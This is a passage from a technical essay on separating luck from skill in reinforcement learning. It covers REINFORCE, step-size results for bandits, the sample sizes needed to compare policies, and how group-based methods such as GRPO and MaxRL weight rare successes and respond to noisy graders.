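where both quantities weight the actions by their old probabilities. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating successes raises the overall rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the better action. This quantity also equals a standard measure of how far the policy's action probabilities move (the chi-squared divergence). A developer can therefore detect a useless round of imitation from the fact that the policy has barely changed, without running new trials.

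The theorem assumes that each trial either succeeds or fails, that the policy has some chance of success from every situation, and that the new policy matches the formula exactly. The last assumption matters most for telling luck from skill, because a real learner must estimate the success rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose two actions are about equally good and equally common, and only three successes are recorded. There is a one in four chance that all three came from the same action, and a learner that copied them exactly would then stop taking the other action. Russo acknowledges that the guarantee of improvement does not cover errors from limited data.

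### Does the theorem answer the gambling example?

Russo attributes the failures of return-conditioned learning to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. The gambling game has payoffs of different sizes, so someone has to decide what counts as success, such as a payoff of exactly 5 or exactly 1.

Russo also gives a criterion that matches the goal of a high average payoff. It rescales every payoff to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of labelling the trial a success. In the gambling game, −15 becomes 0, −6 becomes 0.45, 1 becomes 0.8 and 5 becomes 1. The big gamble then counts as a success 50% of the time, the small gamble 62.5% and the safe action 80%. The random labels add luck to each trial, but unlike the other criteria, they make heavy losses count against an action.

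Applying the formula once to each criterion, starting from a policy that chooses at random and loses 2.17 on average, gives these results:

| Success means | Success rate before | Success rate after | Average payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payoff of 5 | 17% | 50% | −5.00 |
| A payoff of 1 | 50% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Any positive payoff | 67% | 75% | −1.38 |
| Rescaled payoff | 64% | 67% | −1.69 |

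The success rate rises in every row, as the theorem requires. But when success means a payoff of 5, the policy's success rate triples while its losses more than double, which supports Russo's diagnosis. With the rescaled payoff, the average payoff improves, as the theorem guarantees.

But the average payoff improves only from −2.17 to −1.69, and the policy still takes one of the two gambles 58% of the time. If the learner repeats the procedure with unlimited new trials each time, the average payoff becomes positive after six rounds and reaches 0.97 after about twenty. So Paster and colleagues are still right that one round of copying won't find the safe action, however many trials are on record. Russo's theorem adds a way to copy that at least improves the average payoff.

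A mismatched criterion can do better than the matched one, as the payoff of 1 does here. Russo demonstrates this with 100 actions, where 99 have volatile payoffs averaging 0.5 and one reliably yields about 0.9. Counting only fairly high payoffs as successes picks out the reliable action and beats the matched criterion. If the threshold is too high, the volatile actions exceed it more often than the reliable one does, and the average payoff falls below its starting level. A learner would need a good idea of each action's average payoff to know which threshold is safe, and with that it could choose the best action directly.

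If the learner collects new trials after every small update, instead of fully imitating one batch of successes, success conditioning becomes REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Policy gradients avoid the flaw in the gambling example because they weight each action by all the returns that follow it, including the losses.

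## Can a learner improve without telling luck from skill?

A policy-gradient learner doesn't distinguish earned rewards from lucky ones. After each trial, it makes the actions it took slightly more probable, in proportion to the return. Many of these updates reinforce lucky actions, but the method can still work because the updates only have to move the policy toward higher expected return on average.

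### The REINFORCE update

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of reinforcement learning algorithms called REINFORCE. On average, their updates follow the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the expected return fastest.

The obvious way to find this direction is to nudge one weight, run many trials to see whether the average return goes up, and repeat for every other weight. Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, note that this is impractical for most problems and give a short derivation that avoids it.

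Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy produces a particular trial $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for the return of that trial. The expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Changing the weights changes how probable each trial is but not what it returns, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$$

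The learner can't compute this sum, because it would have to list every possible trial. But multiplying and dividing each term by $p_\theta(\tau)$ turns the sum into an average over the trials that the policy actually produces:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The learner can therefore run one trial and use the quantity in brackets as its estimate of the gradient. This estimate may be far off or even point the wrong way, but it is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true gradient.

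The learner also doesn't need to know how the environment works. The probability of a trial is a product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the weights. That leaves

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

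where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. A coding agent can compute this update without any idea of how often downloads time out, and nothing in it predicts a reward.

For language models, the sum runs over every token in the answer. Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that a single pass or fail at the end multiplies all of the terms equally. If a patch passes, the update reinforces the useless detours along with the step that fixed the bug. The update is still an unbiased estimate, but in the worst case its variance grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long could have a hundred times the variance.

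### A two-action example

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The policy keeps a score for each action and picks the one with the higher score more often. The scores start equal, so at first it picks each action half the time.

With two actions, the REINFORCE update is simple. The score of the action taken rises by the step size times the reward times one minus that action's probability, and the other score falls by the same amount. With a step size of 1, B's score changes like this:

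| What happens | Probability | Change to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy picks B and it pays | 0.30 | +0.5 |
| The policy picks A and it pays | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| The action doesn't pay | 0.45 | 0 |

The average change is $0.30 \times 0.5 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, which correctly favours B. The standard deviation is 0.37, about fifteen times as large. Of the updates that change anything, 45% favour the worse action.

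If the learner holds the policy fixed and adds up the updates over $n$ trials, the total averages $0.025n$, while its standard deviation grows more slowly, as $0.37\sqrt{n}$. After 100 trials, the total averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 3.7, so it may well have the wrong sign. The average reaches twice the standard deviation after about 876 trials and nearly seven times the standard deviation after 10,000.

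An explicit test would need fewer trials here. A learner that ran each action equally often and compared the average payoffs would reach the same standard after about 392 trials. REINFORCE needs more because its total also depends on how often the policy happened to pick each action. If the policy happens to pick A more often for a while, A collects more successes and its score goes up, even though A is worse. A baseline removes most of this effect, as a later section explains. But the explicit test shows only whether B beats A, while a REINFORCE update adjusts every weight in a network at once.

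An unbiased update can also be very inefficient. Suppose every trial carried a penalty of 100. The average update would still be 0.025, because the penalty affects both actions equally. But each update would move B's score up or down by about 50, so the learner would need about 16 million trials instead of 876.

### Small steps as a form of averaging

A real learner updates its policy as it goes, rather than holding it fixed for 876 trials. The step size determines how much luck affects the policy.

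The theory goes back to a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro on "stochastic approximation". They wanted to find the setting at which some quantity reaches a target, when every measurement of that quantity contains random error. Their method doesn't average many measurements at one setting before moving to the next. It adjusts the setting after every single measurement, by smaller and smaller amounts. Baxter and Bartlett give the usual conditions on the step sizes $\eta_t$:

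$$\sum_t \eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2 < \infty$$

The first condition keeps the steps from shrinking so fast that the learner stops short of its goal. The second keeps the total variance from luck finite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, while a constant step size meets only the first.

The two-action example shows the trade-off. Call the difference between the scores B's lead. Under the usual softmax rule, a lead of 1 means that the policy picks B 73% of the time. If the policy stayed near 50/50, the average update would widen the lead by 0.05 times the step size, which gives these figures:

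| Step size | Trials for the average update to build a lead of 1 | Standard deviation of the lead by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 0.10 |

With a step size of 1, luck outweighs the real difference. With a step size of 0.01, the policy changes noticeably only after hundreds or thousands of rewards, and by then much of the luck has cancelled out. So a learner that takes small steps averages its rewards, but it stores the average in the policy's scores instead of in a separate tally. It also needs more trials, since reducing the effect of luck by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many.

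### When an early fluke decides what happens next

The table understates the danger of large steps because it assumes the policy stays near 50/50. In practice, each update also changes which action the learner tries next.

With a step size of 1, one early success for A cuts the probability of picking B from 50% to 27%. With a step size of 0.01, it would fall only to 49.75%. The learner then tries B less often, so it gets less evidence that B is better. The average update still favours B, but it shrinks as B is picked less often. It equals $0.1 \times p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking B, so it is about 25 times smaller at $p$ = 1% than at $p$ = 50%.

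In problems like this one, where an agent repeatedly makes a single choice (called bandits, after slot machines), the learner recovers if it has unlimited time. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that REINFORCE ends up choosing the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, however large, if no two actions have the same average reward. The proof splits each score into accumulated progress and accumulated noise, and shows that the progress eventually outweighs the noise.

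The learner must also keep trying more than one action. As the probability of the policy's most likely action approaches 1, the updates shrink because they include a factor of one minus that probability. The combined probability of the other actions therefore can't fall faster than roughly $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of trials. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the learner never stops trying other actions. Some faster variants of policy gradient don't shrink their updates this way and can settle on a bad action forever.

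"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice among four actions, with ten runs of a million trials at each step size. All the runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 found the best action. At a step size of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it after a million trials, and at 1,000, three were. The rewards weren't very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 against a gap of 0.15 between the two best actions.

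Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, tested a noisier case. Each of two actions paid either 1 or −1, with averages of 0.1 and 0. They ran the learner 10,000 times at each of four step sizes and counted the runs that had lost more reward than picking at random would have:

| Step size | After 5,000 trials | After 10,000 trials | After 20,000 trials |
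|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. The failures shrank over time at every step size, as the convergence theorem suggests, but very slowly at 0.5.

Baudry and colleagues prove that, for two actions, the critical step size is close to the gap between the average rewards. With a smaller step size, the total reward lost to mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, while with a larger one it can grow much faster on some problems. The proof relies on an unlucky start in which the better action loses several times in a row, and its probability falls so low that the learner probably won't try it again in the time available.

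So to choose a good step size, a learner has to know roughly how large an improvement it is looking for. If it doesn't, Baudry and colleagues recommend a step size of $\sqrt{\log T / T}$, where $T$ is the number of trials, which is about 0.022 for 20,000 trials. The guarantee for this step size is weaker, but it holds for any gap.

### More than two actions

With two actions, the average update always favours the better one. That stops being true when there are more. Suppose a policy picks A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, and spends the other 60% on several duds that never pay. Its average reward is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.21$. The average update to an action's score is its probability times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the policy's:

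- For A, this is $0.3 \times (0.5 - 0.21) = 0.087$.
- For B, this is $0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.21) = 0.039$.

A's score therefore rises more than twice as fast as B's, even if luck plays no further part. The update still raises the expected return, because moving from the duds to either A or B is a real improvement. But if A became more common than B through an early fluke, the update widens A's lead.

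*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves that this can ruin learning when two actions are nearly equal and many others are much worse. Unless the steps are very small, the learner effectively settles on one of the top two at random while it is still abandoning the bad actions. By the time the bad actions are gone, it chooses that one almost every time, even though it may be the wrong one. Preventing this requires a step size that shrinks with the square of the gap between the top two actions' average rewards. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 calls for steps of around 0.01, and a gap of 0.01 for steps of around 0.0001.

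That result is for an idealised learner that updates continuously. A follow-up paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), shows that steps of about this size are also small enough for the ordinary algorithm. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) confirms that the continuous learner, too, eventually finds the best action at any constant step size.

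Lattimore and Mei et al. both suggest starting with small steps and increasing them, the opposite of what Robbins and Monro did. This makes sense if the main risk is an early fluke, because once the best action is well ahead, larger steps are unlikely to undo its lead. But Lattimore notes that the learner can't observe when this has happened, because the best action is unknown.

### Does learning to act require a model?

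These results are relevant to Demski's argument in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that learning to act depends on learning to predict. Demski calls the missing feedback on untried actions the "gradient gap" and argues that learners normally use a model to fill it.

Demski argues that the algorithms researchers call model-free also contain models, just not learned ones. Many of them train in a simulator, which is a very good model of the environment and lets them run a policy repeatedly. They also usually divide experience into episodes. Episode boundaries, which an animal in the wild doesn't have, amount to an assumption about which actions could have caused which rewards.

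A commenter objected that REINFORCE learns to act without a separate predictive part, and that adding one only makes it more efficient. Demski first answered that REINFORCE still depends on episodes. It can't compute the return until an episode ends, so it would never update if the episode lasted forever. The commenter then proposed a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces all earlier actions, with less credit for those further back.

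Demski largely accepted this and added a section on policy gradients to the essay. The company that can't judge its chief executive from one quarter's earnings could pay the executive a fixed fraction of whatever it earns. Some bonuses will reward bad decisions that happened to turn out well. But if good decisions earn more on average, they also bring larger bonuses on average, and the mistaken rewards are noise that should eventually cancel out.

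Demski's remaining objection is that lucky and unlucky rewards cancel out only if the agent keeps returning to the same situations. This is roughly the condition called ergodicity, which also requires that the effects of the agent's earlier actions eventually fade. Demski writes that real life may be ergodic in principle, but that the universe would end before the averages settled.

Baxter and Bartlett had already analysed a method much like the commenter's. They multiply the credit for past actions by a factor $\beta$ at each step, so an action $k$ steps back gets $\beta^k$ as much credit. The resulting estimate is biased because actions whose effects arrive late get too little credit. But Baxter and Bartlett prove that the bias disappears as $\beta$ approaches 1, and that it is small once the credit reaches back further than the environment's "mixing time", which is roughly how long the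 starting state keeps affecting later states.

The companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), describes how $\beta$ trades bias against variance. The bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by $1-\beta$, and the variance is proportional to $1/(1-\beta)^2$. Moving from $\beta = 0.99$ to $\beta = 0.999$ therefore cuts the bias by a factor of ten but multiplies the variance by a hundred.

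So episodes aren't necessary. But the proof assumes that, for each setting of the weights, the environment settles into the same long-run pattern of states wherever it starts. This is a form of the condition Demski said was needed, and an agent that can make an irreversible mistake doesn't meet it.

Demski's point about simulators is weaker, at least for the coding agents described earlier. They work on real code and real tests, so there is no simulated environment that could be wrong. Their set-up resets the project to its original state before every attempt. The episode boundary is an assumption, but a safe one, because a patch to one project doesn't affect whether a patch to another passes. It is a stretch to call either the reset or the episode boundary a model, if a model is something that predicts the results of an action.

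The exchange therefore shows that Demski's original claim is false as a claim of logical necessity. In a bandit problem, REINFORCE finds the best action without learning to predict rewards or testing its policies separately. But it does need repetition. An agent that faces a choice once and never meets anything like it again has only one reward to learn from, and that reward could be due to either luck or skill.

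### What has to repeat

A learner can improve without seeing the exact same situation twice, as long as its weights carry over from one situation to the next. For example, an agent might play 1,000 slot machines once each. Every machine has the same two buttons, and button A pays 50% of the time while button B pays 60%.

If the agent keeps separate scores for each machine, it learns nothing useful, because it never returns to a machine it has played. It moves towards the better button on 30% of the machines and towards the worse one on 25%. If it uses one pair of scores for all the machines, the 1,000 plays work like 1,000 trials of a single choice, which is more than the 876 needed in the earlier example.

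Now suppose B is better on half the machines and A on the other half, with nothing to show which is which. Updates to the shared scores then cancel out on average, even after a million machines. If the machines where B is better were all red, a policy that sees colour could learn the difference, but from only half the plays for each colour.

Real training falls between these cases. A language model uses the same weights for every bug it tries to fix, so what it learns on one project may carry over to another. How much carries over depends on how similar the bugs are and whether the network processes them similarly. Developers can also repeat a task exactly by resetting it, as Zhang and colleagues did when they ran eight attempts at each task. An agent that learns from one continuous run, without resets, can't repeat tasks this way.

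Repetition also helps only if the errors average to zero, as they do for the coin flip in the maze experiment. If a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, repetition won't remove the error, and REINFORCE would steadily optimize for the wrong goal.

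## How many repeated trials are needed, and what if success is rare?

The most direct way to find out whether a change helped is to run the old and new policies many times each and compare their success rates. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how large the improvement is and how rare success is.

### Comparing two success rates

Suppose the old policy succeeds with probability $p_1$ and the new one with probability $p_2$. The standard formula for the number of trials each policy needs is

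$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The square brackets contain the variance of a single trial under each policy, and the denominator is the square of the difference the learner wants to detect. The other two numbers set the risk of error:

- $z_\alpha$ controls false alarms. At 5% significance it is 1.96, and the test then reports a difference between two equally good policies 5% of the time.
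- $z_\beta$ controls misses. At 80% power it is 0.84, and the test then detects a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time.

With these settings the first factor is about 7.85. Telling 50% from 60% therefore takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials of each policy. Other cases vary enormously:

| Old success rate | New success rate | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
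| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 30% | 33% | 3,760 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 |

Halving the difference from ten points to five quadruples the cost, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. (The previous section's figure of 392 trials for 50% against 60% covered both actions together and used a weaker standard, two standard deviations instead of 2.8.)

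Detecting the gain from 30% to 33%, the first section's example of a real improvement, takes about 7,500 trials in total. That is nearly three quarters of the 10,240 trials that one of Zhang and colleagues' training runs used for all 80 of its updates, so testing every update this way would be impractical.

When success is rare, the number of successes matters more than the number of trials. If the old policy succeeds 1% of the time and the new one 2%, the 2,320 trials of each produce about 23 successes for the old policy and 46 for the new one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, getting the same number of successes takes ten times as many trials.

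The last row shows the breakthrough from the earlier Bayes example. The formula is only rough for such small numbers, but confirming a jump from 2% to 50% clearly takes few trials. Small improvements take many more, and most updates in reinforcement learning are small.

Two simple changes reduce the number of trials needed. If the old policy's success rate is already known from long experience, only the new policy has to be tested, and 194 trials are enough to tell 60% from 50%. Both policies can also be run on the same tasks. Suppose the old policy solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The result of a trial on a random task has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from luck within a task and 0.16 from differences between tasks. If the improvement is similar on every task, using the same tasks for both policies removes the 0.16 and cuts the number of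 trials by almost two thirds.

### Adaptive testing

The formula fixes the number of trials in advance, which wastes trials if the difference is large. Checking the results along the way and stopping once they look significant makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. A learner that applies the 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will report a difference between two identical policies about 19% of the time. Adaptive methods avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

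Racing is an adaptive method for choosing among many options. The learner tries the options in turn and keeps a range of plausible success rates for each. It drops an option when the top of that option's range falls below the bottom of the leader's. It drops much worse options early, so most of the trials go to options with success rates close to the leader's.

Successive halving uses a fixed total number of trials. For example, a learner with 64 strategies might try each one ten times, keep the best 32, try those 20 times each, and so on until two finalists get 320 trials each. Each of the six rounds uses 640 trials, for a total of 3,840. Across all rounds, the finalists get 630 trials each, whereas an equal split would have given every strategy 60.

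When success is rare, the method is most likely to go wrong in the early rounds. If the best strategy succeeds 2% of the time and the others 1%, the best one has an 82% chance of failing all of its first ten trials. It then survives the first cut only if a random tie-break favours it.

There is also a limit to what any adaptive method can save. Suppose a method must find the best option with an error probability of at most $\delta$, whatever the success rates are. On average it must then try each inferior option $i$ at least this many times:

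$$\frac{(1-2\delta)\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\mathrm{KL}(p_i,\,p_{\text{best}})}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The KL term measures the average evidence one trial provides that an option's success rate is $p$ rather than $q$. With fewer trials, the method could not rule out that the option was better than the leader.

At a 5% error probability, the numerator is 2.65. If the best strategy succeeds 60% of the time, a strategy that succeeds 10% of the time needs at least 5 trials on average, and one that succeeds 50% of the time needs at least 130. With 100 strategies, one at 60%, nine at 50% and ninety at 10%, the minimum total is about 1,700 trials, most of them for the nine strategies at 50%. Giving every strategy 385 trials would take 38,500.

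But if all 99 rivals succeed 50% of the time, any method needs at least about 13,000 trials on average. If one strategy succeeds 2% of the time and the other 99 succeed 1% of the time, the minimum is about 85,000. The bound therefore rules out finding a slightly better strategy by trying each one a few times, however the learner schedules the trials. It assumes that trying one strategy gives no information about the others, so it doesn't apply to a learner that can pool results from similar strategies.

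### Group sampling

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a different kind of repeated trial, in which the agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the average reward of each group of attempts as the baseline. All the attempts in a group come from the same policy, so they can show how hard the task currently is for the agent but not whether the last update helped.

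In the earlier example of two actions that pay off 50% and 60% of the time, REINFORCE without a baseline needs 876 trials before its average update reaches twice the standard deviation. With the policy's average reward of 0.55 as the baseline, it needs only 392, as few as an explicit test. A group average is a slightly noisier version of that baseline.

The leave-one-out variant, RLOO, compares each trial's reward with the average of the others in its group. If one trial in 16 succeeds, the success has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 1/15 ≈ −0.07. Subtracting the average of the whole group instead gives 0.94 and −0.06. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the two versions differ by a constant factor, here 15/16, so a slight change in step size makes them identical.

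A group teaches nothing if every trial gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. For a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ trials, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a 1% success rate, the chance that all 16 trials fail is 85%. The agent would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of at least one success. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight trials. That figure includes groups for problems that the model nearly always solves.

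Small groups give weaker updates even when they contain both successes and failures. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 trials per group for a task solved half the time, 36 for one solved 10% of the time and 69 for one solved 5% of the time for its average update to reach 95% of the strength it would have with an unlimited group. A single group size for all tasks therefore uses too many trials on medium tasks and too few on hard ones.

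One common remedy, used in the DAPO algorithm, is to discard the uniform groups and sample more until the batch is full. At a 1% success rate, this takes about 108 trials for each group of 16 that the learner keeps.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that discarding groups also distorts the baseline. Any group of 16 that is kept has a success rate of at least 1/16, so a task with a true rate of 1% appears to have a rate of about 7%, which makes its successes look less surprising than they are.

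### How much should a rare success count?

GRPO has one more step, which is to divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If $k$ of $G$ trials succeed, each success gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,/\,G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

If one trial in 16 succeeds, its normalized advantage is √15 ≈ 3.9; if eight succeed, each gets 1. The formula depends only on the number of successes, so a lone success gets 3.9 whether it was a breakthrough or a fluke. 16 trials are also too few to distinguish the two, because one success in 16 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%.

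Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO should not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because this gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes this step. It also removes the division by answer length, which penalized long wrong answers less than short ones.

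MaxRL goes the other way. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divide by the group's average reward, which makes rare successes count for even more than in GRPO. The advantage of each success in a group of 16 is then:

| Successes in 16 trials | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 3 |
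| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

These choices change the learner's objective. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $p$, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and MaxRL maximises the average of $\log p$. Suppose one update raises the success rate on one task from 1% to 2%, and another raises it on a different task from 50% to 51%. Both updates raise Dr. GRPO's objective by the same amount. The first raises GRPO's objective about four times as much as the second does, and MaxRL's about 35 times as much.

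The choice also determines how much harm a lucky success can do. Suppose success doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so each update moves the policy in a random direction. In Dr. GRPO, a group with one success typically moves the policy about half as far as a group with eight. In GRPO the two groups move it equally far, and in MaxRL the group with one success moves it almost four times as far. Luck matters most in groups with a single success, because there are no other successes to average it with, and MaxRL gives these groups the most influence.

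### Does the extra weight pay off?

Tajwar and colleagues have a principled reason for the logarithm. Models that classify images or predict text normally train by maximising the log-probability of the right answer. Reinforcement learning can't do this directly when it only sees whether an attempt passed. But the logarithm can be written as a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

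Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ attempts fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. MaxRL effectively includes more terms as the group gets larger, so extra trials improve the objective as well as reduce noise. With 16 trials, a task with a 1% success rate gets about 14 times its weight in ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times for the full logarithm. The shortfall comes from groups with no successes, which still provide no learning signal.

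MaxRL has produced strong results with accurate graders. In one experiment, a small network learned to solve randomly generated mazes with 128 trials per maze. It solved 39.6% of new mazes on the first attempt when trained with GRPO and 84.4% when trained with MaxRL. In a separate comparison of group sizes, MaxRL with four trials per maze did better than leave-one-out with 128.

On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL mainly increased the share of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. With MaxRL, the model solved 33.2% on the first attempt and 83.4% within 1,024 attempts, compared with 29.3% and 48.8% with GRPO. MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook the other methods only after about 30 passes through the training problems.

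In experiments with programming tasks at Meta, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues found that emphasizing hard tasks has limits (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). They note that the signal from hard tasks is noisy and rests on very few successes. As training goes on, the unsolved tasks are also increasingly those with faulty grading or those beyond the model's reach, so if the emphasis on hard tasks stays fixed, noise makes up a growing share of each update. On competitive programming problems, the weightings that did best over 100 attempts put the most emphasis on tasks with success rates of 25% to 40%.

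Their method, FADE, shifts the emphasis during training to match the current average success rate, concentrating on hard tasks early and easier ones later. It outperformed the best fixed weightings. The earlier Bayes example also suggested this approach, though for a different reason.

### MaxRL with noisy rewards

A grader that passes wrong answers is especially dangerous for MaxRL. If all 16 attempts at a task fail and the grader wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of 15. If the grader has a 10% chance of passing each failed attempt, 81% of groups with no real success would contain at least one false success.

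Tajwar and colleagues did not study this. They found that the noise in MaxRL's updates, relative to the average update, falls as groups get larger, but that noise came from sampling attempts.

The most direct evidence is a small student project at Stanford. Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In some runs they flipped each training reward with a probability of 10%, so that successes became failures and vice versa. They then tested the trained models with correct grading:

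| Training | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | 51.3% | 78.0% |
| 10% of rewards flipped | 29.8% | 74.0% |
| 10% flipped, with less weight on rare successes early in training | 41.9% | 76.0% |

The flipped rewards lowered the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt much more than the chance of solving it eventually. Reducing the weight of groups with few successes early in training recovered about half of the first-attempt loss. Each row is a single training run, and the authors report that repeated runs of one set-up varied by about two percentage points, and by substantially more on single attempts when the noise was high. The four-point drop over 32 attempts is therefore weak evidence of a real loss.

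They also used recorded attempts at the puzzle to calculate how much of MaxRL's weight would go to false successes. The share was 4.5% with 1% of rewards flipped and 30.8% with 10% flipped.

It is less clear whether MaxRL is more fragile than other methods. Budianu and Bejar compared it with leave-one-out under noise only in a toy problem with 48 tasks and 12 possible actions. Flipping 20% of rewards cut leave-one-out's success rate from 89% to 70% and MaxRL's from 67% to 25%. That fits the arithmetic above, but MaxRL was already behind without noise, which was not the case in the experiments with real models. A convincing test would train the same language model with each method on the same flipped rewards.

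A steady rate of false positives may also cancel MaxRL's intended advantage. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that adding a constant $a$ to every reward changes MaxRL's weight on a task from $1/p$ to $1/(p+a)$. Wrong answers that pass at a steady rate should have a similar effect. With $a = 0.1$, the weight on a task solved 1% of the time falls from 100 to about 9, so most of the emphasis on hard tasks disappears.

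Larger groups of trials only partly protect against grader error, because attempts at the same task often trigger the same error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures across eight trials of a task, but notes that task difficulty may explain part of it. If we take the correlation at face value, eight trials would reveal only about as much about the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent trials.

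### What groups cost

Raising the group size from 8 to 300 would usually produce a success on tasks with a 1% success rate, but Zhang and colleagues' training run would then need almost 40 times as many trials. If the number of trials per update stays fixed, larger groups mean fewer tasks per update. A batch of 128 trials can cover 128 tasks once, 16 tasks eight times or 8 tasks sixteen times.

With fewer tasks, each update depends more on which tasks are drawn. Suppose again that the agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. An estimate of its overall success rate from one trial on each of 128 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With eight trials on each of 16 tasks, the standard deviation is about 10 points.

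Repeating the same task may also matter less than expected, because improvement carries over between tasks. When Decugis and colleagues trained a model to fix software bugs, its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks they tracked, and from 44% to 77% on a standard test set it had never trained on. The updates evidently averaged rewards across many bugs, which is consistent with the previous section's example of shared slot-machine scores.

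Repeated trials can also delay learning, because a group's average isn't available until its slowest trial ends. If 5% of trials run very long, 56% of groups of 16 will contain at least one. Developers can keep the other machines busy with new trials, but Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the policy may have changed by the time the group is complete, so the learner updates from out-of-date behaviour. A value function can supply a baseline from a single trial and avoid the wait.

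Finally, every trial in a group has to start from the same situation. Developers can reset a software project, but restoring the starting situation is harder when a robot has just broken something or a customer remembers the agent's first attempt at a negotiation.

### Learning without restarts

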